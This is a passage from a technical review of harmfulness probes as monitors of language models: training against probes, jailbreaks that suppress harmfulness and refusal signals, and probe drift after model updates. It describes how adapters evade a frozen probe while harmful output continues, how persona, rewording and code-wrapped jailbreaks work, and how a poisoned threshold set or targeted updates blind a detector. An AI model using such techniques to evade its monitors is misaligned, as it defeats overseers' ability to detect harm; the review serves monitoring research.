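Joint training and training against the probe conflict only on text that looks harmful. Suppose a harmful token has a raw score of 2. In joint training, the slope of the loss is $\sigma(2)-1=-0.12$, so the adapters raise the score further. In training against the probe, the slope is 1, so the adapters lower it. For a harmless token with a score of −2, joint training lowers the score slightly, and the loss for training against the probe is already zero.

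Adapters trained against a probe can reduce the loss in two ways. The model can write less harmful text, or it can write the same text with activations that the probe no longer classifies as harmful. A developer wants the first, but the loss doesn't distinguish between them.

### Toxicity probes as a training signal

Wehner and Fritz tried two versions of this with Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, by having it reply to toxic online comments. One version used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. They sampled five answers to each comment and used a probe to choose the least and most toxic as the pair. This method passes no gradient through the probe. For comparison, they also chose pairs with a classifier that reads only the text.

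In supervised fine-tuning, Wehner and Fritz trained the model to predict the toxic comments and added the probe's toxicity score to the loss as a penalty. The gradient does pass through the probe here, but the probe stays fixed. After training, they tested the probe used in the penalty, other probes fitted before training but not used in it, and new probes fitted to the trained model's activations.

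| Training | Toxic answers (%) | AUROC, training probe | AUROC, other old probes | AUROC, fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

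Before training, about 22% to 23% of the answers were toxic. DPO lowered this share with either kind of label. The penalty in supervised fine-tuning made little difference, since the change from 38% to 35% is only three answers out of 100. When one probe was used as the penalty, its AUROC was 0.03 lower than without the penalty. The model may have partly evaded that probe, but a new probe still detected toxicity easily, with an AUROC of 0.973.

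Fresh probes had the lowest AUROC after DPO with the text classifier, which used no probe in training. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing pairs by probe score favors keeping the features that the probe uses. The evidence is weak because they trained each version only once. If the AUROC of 0.770 comes from the same 100 answers as the toxicity rate, it depends on about 11 toxic answers and could easily be off by 0.1.

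### Frozen, updated and reinitialised probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tests the method on harmful requests. The researchers, from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, used Mistral-7B, which had not been trained to refuse, and a version of Llama-3-8B whose refusals had been removed. They fitted probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless responses from BeaverTails. Training then ran for up to 50 steps. In each step, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the loss penalised any token that the probe at layer 19 did not confidently rate harmless. A KL penalty on ordinary conversations discouraged other changes in the model's behaviour.

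They compared a frozen probe with one that continued to train after every step and one refitted from scratch each time. The harmfulness scores in the table range from 0 to 1 and come from an automated judge. The 40 harmful prompts were asked either directly or with a compliant opening already written into the model's answer. Relative utility is the average of the model's MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval scores, each as a percentage of the original model's, calculated here from rounded scores.

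| Model and linear probe | Harmfulness, direct request | Harmfulness, prewritten opening | Relative utility (%) | AUROC, fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.73 | 0.77 | 100 | 0.88 |
| Mistral, frozen | 0.61 | 0.60 | 103 | 0.88 |
| Mistral, updated | 0.06 | 0.03 | 97 | 0.87 |
| Mistral, reinitialised | 0.09 | 0.12 | 96 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3, before training | 0.76 | 0.72 | 100 | 0.89 |
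| Llama-3, frozen | 0.53 | 0.41 | 99 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3, updated | 0.22 | 0.14 | 97 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3, reinitialised | 0.10 | 0.16 | 95 | 0.90 |

With a frozen probe, the training loss fell to zero, yet the models still answered most harmful requests. Harmful and harmless activations had shifted together across the probe's fixed boundary, and a newly trained probe could still separate them.

Updating the probe removes this shortcut. Harmfulness then fell sharply, and by about as much whether the probe continued from its old weights or started from scratch. In both cases, the probe's weights rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training.

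The utility figures look better partly because the researchers took from each run the least harmful version that kept at least 95% of the original utility. The updated probe reduced the instruction-following score from 0.58 to 0.51 on Llama-3 and from 0.45 to 0.39 on Mistral, but each score comes from only 100 prompts.

A harmfulness score near zero can mean that the model gave a strange or incoherent answer to a harmful request. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the answers from the selected models trained with updated probes. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the adapted Llama-3 gave a recipe for a "bomb" chicken dish. Other answers repeated the same sentence or counted upwards, and this was especially common with Mistral.

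*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports the same result with a frozen probe, and also much less harmful output with updated and reinitialised probes. It probably shouldn't count as a replication, because its design is so similar that it may be an earlier account of the same work.

The fresh probe's AUROC is also limited evidence that harm stays detectable. It is the highest value across all layers, and harm became harder to detect in some later layers when the researchers reinitialised the probe at every step. They also fitted and tested the fresh probe on BeaverTails responses, which came from other models. The AUROC therefore shows that the adapted model still distinguishes harmful text it reads, but not that a probe would catch every harmful answer it writes. On harmful prompts from a source not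 used for training or evaluation, fresh probes still reached at least 0.93, close to the original models' 0.95 and 0.98.

The method also worked for dishonesty. On a test that pressures a model to contradict its own stated beliefs, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with an updated linear probe, and its answers stayed coherent. A fresh dishonesty probe reached 0.98 on text like its training data but only 0.72 on the honesty test. A probe on the original model reached only 0.73 on that test, so transfer was already weak before the training.

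### What this implies for joint training

The frozen probe's failure doesn't carry over to joint training, because there the adapters aren't rewarded for hiding harmful text from the probe. The success of updated probes also doesn't show that a jointly trained probe is robust. Updating helped in these experiments because the adapters were trained to evade the probe, whereas joint training includes no search for harmful text that the probe misses.

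The results suggest that joint training is unlikely to erase the model's distinction between harmful and harmless text. Even adapters trained to make harmful text look harmless left it almost as detectable as before. However, the training runs were short, which limits this evidence, and longer or more intensive training might weaken the distinction more.

The results also show the risk of applying a retention loss only to ordinary text. The KL penalty kept benchmark scores close to the original model's, but answers to harmful requests changed completely. Unlike training against a probe, merging in an adapter trained for detection isn't supposed to change those answers.

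The safety of joint training also depends on how the developer uses the probe afterwards. If another round of training uses the probe's scores as a reward or penalty, that round trains the model against the probe.

### HARC

The adapters in *HARC* strengthen a harmfulness signal, rather than lowering it, and link it to refusal. The method produces no detector, but it is closer to joint training than the previous experiments were in how it treats harmful activations.

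The study found that jailbreaks can suppress the model's separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, individually or together, while the model reads the prompt. Prompts that assign the model an unrestricted persona left the harmfulness signal active but suppressed refusal. Repeatedly rewording the request did the reverse, and hiding it in code suppressed both. Once the model was writing the harmful answer, the harmfulness signal was strong for the first two attacks and weaker for the code attack. This suggests that a probe on the response could catch some attacks that a probe on the prompt would miss.

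For a harmful prompt, the adapters minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{harmful}} = \max(0,\,m-\cos(h_1,v_{\mathrm{harm}}))+\max(0,\,m-\cos(h_2,v_{\mathrm{refusal}}))$$

where $h_1$ is the activation at the end of the request, $h_2$ is the activation just before the answer, and $m$ is the similarity that training aims for. For harmless prompts, the loss penalises any positive similarity to either direction. The harmfulness terms therefore act like a detection loss for a linear probe with weights $v_{\mathrm{harm}}$. These weights come from the difference between average harmful and harmless activations, and the researchers update them every 200 steps. The full loss also applies the same idea to the response, trains the model on written refusals, and includes a KL penalty on harmless conversations.

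The table compares HARC with RR and with ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts and refusals. All figures are percentages, and lower is better in every column except MMLU.

| Model and method | Jailbreaks that succeeded, average of four attacks | Code attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0 | 35.0 | 10.9 | 69.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on refusals | 15.7 | 45.5 | 23.9 | 69.9 |
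| Llama-3.1-8B, RR | 12.0 | 27.7 | 11.3 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2 | 29.0 | 3.5 | 69.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 63.2 | 41.7 | 9.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned on refusals | 25.7 | 50.5 | 33.9 | 76.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, RR | 50.9 | 39.2 | 5.7 | 76.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3 | 34.0 | 2.6 | 76.3 |

HARC made both models more resistant to jailbreaks and less likely to refuse harmless prompts. So making harm more prominent in the activations doesn't have to cause more false refusals, at least when the loss also pushes harmless prompts the other way. But the comparison with fine-tuning doesn't isolate the effect of the two directions, because HARC also has a KL penalty. And because HARC trains on written refusals and strengthens the refusal direction directly, we can't infer from these results whether a detection loss alone would make a model refuse more often.

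The code attack remained the hardest to stop. The researchers say this is because its activations are almost at right angles to both directions, which leaves the loss with hardly any gradient. This explanation seems mistaken, because the gradient of a cosine similarity with respect to the activation is largest at a right angle. A more likely reason is that the harmful training prompts did not include code attacks, so the loss never acted on their activations. Joint training is also vulnerable to this problem, because its gradient can create a signal that the original model lacked, but only for the kinds of harmful text in its training data.

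## What happens to the detector when the model or the adapter changes?

Fine-tuning a model can make an existing probe less accurate or change how often it raises false alarms, because the probe's weights and threshold were fitted to the activations of one version of the model. Refitting the probe on the new activations usually restores its accuracy. Merging a detection adapter into the model can cause the same problems for any probe the developer fitted to the original model, but not for the probe trained jointly with the adapter.

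If an update moves every text's score by the same amount, only the threshold is wrong. If it moves some scores more than others, the probe may also start to rank harmless texts above harmful ones.

### How much accuracy an old probe loses

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models. Some updates only quantised the model, storing its weights with fewer bits. Others fine-tuned it with rank-16 adapters to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or remove personal information from text. Duan tested these adapters both kept separate from the model's weights and merged into them, and also trained an adapter on a quantised model (QLoRA). With four kinds of probe, six layers and five training samples, this gave 2,520 comparisons.

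| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more (% of comparisons) | AUROC ended below 0.70 (% of comparisons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation only | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8 to 3.3 | 0 |
| Separate adapter | −0.037 | 43.3 | 13.8 |
| Merged adapter | −0.038 | 43.2 | 13.8 |
| Adapter on a quantised model | −0.057 | 53.8 | 13.8 |

Harmfulness probes lost at least 0.05 of AUROC in 36% of all comparisons. A third of all comparisons involved only quantisation, which rarely did any damage, so that share must have been at least 50% among the comparisons with an adapter. Across all updates, the median loss for harmfulness probes was only 0.024 of AUROC, but 10 percentage points of recall at a 1% false positive rate.

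Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of comparisons. The most stable probes, with large drops in 8%, distinguished dangerous XSTest prompts from safe ones that only sound dangerous. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, got a different result with the same prompts. On Qwen2.5-3B, their standard probes lost roughly 0.08 to 0.10 AUROC after a small amount of refusal training with adapters. Probes that used an activation's angular distance to a shared set of reference points lost much less. A developer therefore can't assume that a probe will stay accurate after an update just because a similar one did on another model.

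An updated model's activations usually still contain the information the detector needs. In 42 comparisons, Duan retrained the probe on those activations and recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC.

Nobody seems to have tested how a merged detection adapter affects other probes. Duan's merged adapters are the closest case, but they were trained without a detection or retention loss. Duan suggests that quantisation does little damage because it is meant to preserve the model's output, as is a KL penalty. But joint training deliberately moves activations, and a KL penalty allows any movement that doesn't affect the next token. The penalty may therefore preserve the model's text without protecting other probes. Penalising changes to the activations those probes read would protect them more directly, but might also limit the gain in detection.

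### How a shift in scores can multiply false alarms

Suppose a probe's raw scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 for harmless texts, a mean of 3 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1%. An update then adds the same number to every score, and the developer keeps the old threshold.

| Change in every score | False positive rate (%) | Recall (%) | AUROC |
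|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 75 | 0.983 |
| +1 | 9.2 | 95 | 0.983 |
| −1 | 0.04 | 37 | 0.983 |

AUROC is the same in every row because the ranking doesn't change. For a service with a million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, the upward shift would let the detector catch 20 more harmful exchanges but raise the number of false alarms from about 10,000 to 92,000. After the downward shift, the detector would raise few false alarms but miss most of the harmful exchanges. Moving the threshold by the same amount as the scores would undo either change.

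Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that updating a model can make a frozen probe flag more harmless prompts or miss more harmful ones. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then replaced the model with a later public version. Replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version raised the false positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. Replacing the first instruction-tuned version with the second reduced recall from 74% to 37%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

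In 18 such comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. Duan's criteria (a fall of 0.05 in AUROC or a final AUROC below 0.70) would not have flagged any of them.

Real updates also change how widely the scores spread. Shire and Kim looked at 120 comparisons across different layers in which the false positive rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5. Assuming a constant shift in the scores predicted the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in only 32 of them. Allowing the spread to change as well raised the number to 103.

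### Longer LoRA training did not do more damage

Public releases usually change a model more than one adapter would, so Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral-7B with rank-16 adapters for 25, 100 and 400 steps. The damage was greatest after 25 steps, although they had predicted that it would grow with training.

After 25 steps of training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the false positive rate was off target by a factor of about 10. The factor was 4.6 after 100 steps and between 5 and 8 after 400. With Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, it stayed between 1.4 and 1.6. These factors are geometric averages over the model's layers. Each setting had only one training run, so the differences between training lengths could partly be chance, but the error was much larger with safety training at all three lengths.

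Shire and Kim think the safety adapters moved harmless prompts towards the side the probe associates with harm. The average movement was nearly at right angles to the probe's weights, but large enough for even a small component along them to matter. It was about twice as large after 25 steps as after 100 or 400.

A harmfulness-detection adapter is trained on similar text, so it seems more likely than an adapter for an unrelated skill to disturb other harmfulness probes. This is an inference, because the safety adapters in this experiment were trained to write answers rather than detect harm.

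AUROC again gave little warning, falling by a median of about 0.009 across the nine LoRA runs at the layers the probes used. That is much less than the 0.037 drop in Duan's experiment, and Shire and Kim can't explain the difference.

### Which repairs work

The easiest repair is to set a new threshold. Shire and Kim took the 1,000 harmless prompts they had used to set the old one, scored them with the updated model, and chose a threshold that again flagged 1%. In nine comparisons with public releases, this brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%. Resetting the threshold requires no new labels, but it doesn't always restore recall. On one dataset, recall for the instruction-tuned Mistral was 35% with the new threshold, compared with 40% before the update.

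The stored prompts must be harmless and represent ordinary use. If the threshold may flag at most 1% of 1,000 stored prompts, no more than ten can score at or above it. If someone replaces ten with harmful prompts that score very high, the new threshold ends up above every harmless prompt. In a test of this replacement, the detector caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. Setting the threshold on unfiltered user traffic carries a similar risk.

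Duan tried a repair that changes neither the probe nor its threshold. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and gives the probe the mapped activations. This worked in all 111 comparisons that needed repair. Duan's standard was lenient, since recovering half of the lost AUROC counted as a repair, but harmfulness probes recovered fully, to about 0.95.

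Shire and Kim tried two versions of this realignment, and neither reliably fixed the false positive rate. The rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine LoRA runs with one kind of map and in three of them with the other. A developer who realigns the activations should still check the threshold.

An operator can find most threshold problems by counting how many stored harmless prompts the detector now flags. In Shire and Kim's comparisons across layers, this method identified 94% of the cases where the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, while a check based on Duan's AUROC criteria identified only 2%. Counting flagged prompts also correctly cleared 89% of the other cases.

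However, harmless prompts can't show whether the detector has stopped recognising one kind of harm. Shire and Kim trained updates to hide particular categories from a probe. For one category, in three of five runs, neither overall AUROC nor a check on harmless prompts' scores revealed the problem. A separate set of labelled harmful prompts did, so an operator should keep one too.

### Sparse autoencoders on an adapted model

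Interpretability tools can also go out of date. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to recognisable features of the text.

In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trained adapters of rank 4 to 32 on Gemma-2-9B and fed only the difference between the adapted and original activations to autoencoders from *Gemma Scope*, a public collection trained on the original model. The autoencoders' reconstruction error was 1.13 to 2.46 times the size of that difference, so an output of zero would have been more accurate. New autoencoders trained on the differences reduced the error by 46% to 86%.

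This doesn't show that the old autoencoders fail on the adapted model's full activations. They were trained to reconstruct full activations, and part of their output is a constant vector that has no reason to appear in a difference between two activations. The adapted model's full activations stayed very similar to the original ones, scoring at least 0.93 on a scale where 1 means the same structure. The adapters left the model's answers to test prompts unchanged, so the experiment can't show that the autoencoders missed anything that affected its behaviour.

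*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) gives more direct evidence that features can change while activations look much the same. Chopra fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B, without adapters, to refuse harmful requests. At a late layer, the activations before and after training had a cosine similarity of 0.98, but the similarity of the autoencoder's feature values was only 0.71. A small change in an activation can switch several features on or off, so someone reading individual features may see a large difference.

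An autoencoder can still work after the model is fine-tuned. *Gemma Scope* (2024) applied autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to the instruction-tuned version. Replacing the tuned model's activations with these autoencoders' reconstructions hurt its predictions only slightly more than using reconstructions from autoencoders trained on the tuned model itself.

Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a retrained autoencoder's features are as useful as before. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained small models on their own output, then fine-tuned the autoencoders to match. Reconstruction largely recovered. On Pythia-160M, a probe that used all the features also recovered, but probes limited to the few most useful features did not. The information remained but had spread over more features.

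Gupte and colleagues explain this with a simplified linear autoencoder. Rotating its dictionary within the same subspace leaves every reconstruction unchanged, but can spread what one feature represented across many. This training was much more disruptive than merging one adapter should be. Still, a developer who uses an autoencoder to inspect a model should check its features, not just its reconstructions, after adding a detection adapter.

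### What each design needs after a change

A frozen-activation probe is easier to maintain. While the model stays the same, the developer can refit the probe on stored activations whenever new labelled examples arrive. After a model update, those activations are out of date, but the developer can run the same labelled texts through the new model once and refit the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reused the same labelled prompts and answers in this way throughout training.

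With a merged adapter, the developer can also refit only the probe, using the adapted model's activations. This takes just as little compute and doesn't change the model's output, but the probe can only use information already in those activations. If that isn't enough, the developer has to retrain the adapter, which changes the chat model too.

| What changes | Frozen-activation probe | Merged adapter with its probe |
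|---|---|---|
| New labelled examples, same model | Refit on stored activations | Refit the probe; if that isn't enough, retrain the adapter and test the model's capability again |
| Further fine-tuning of the model | Run the labelled texts again, then refit the probe and reset the threshold | Try the same repair first; retrain the adapter if detection remains poor |
| A new base model | Collect activations and fit a new probe | Train a new adapter and probe, then test capability |
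| The developer replaces or removes the adapter | Recheck the probe if it reads the adapted model's activations | Fit a new probe and recheck every other probe on the model |

This comparison is inferred from how the methods work, as nobody seems to have measured the effort of maintaining a merged detection adapter over several updates. Training may be the smaller part of that effort. Obeso and colleagues trained their 8B hallucination detector in under two hours, but each new merged adapter requires testing the model's general capability, its refusals and every other probe that reads its activations. A side-path adapter avoids these tests when only the detector changes.
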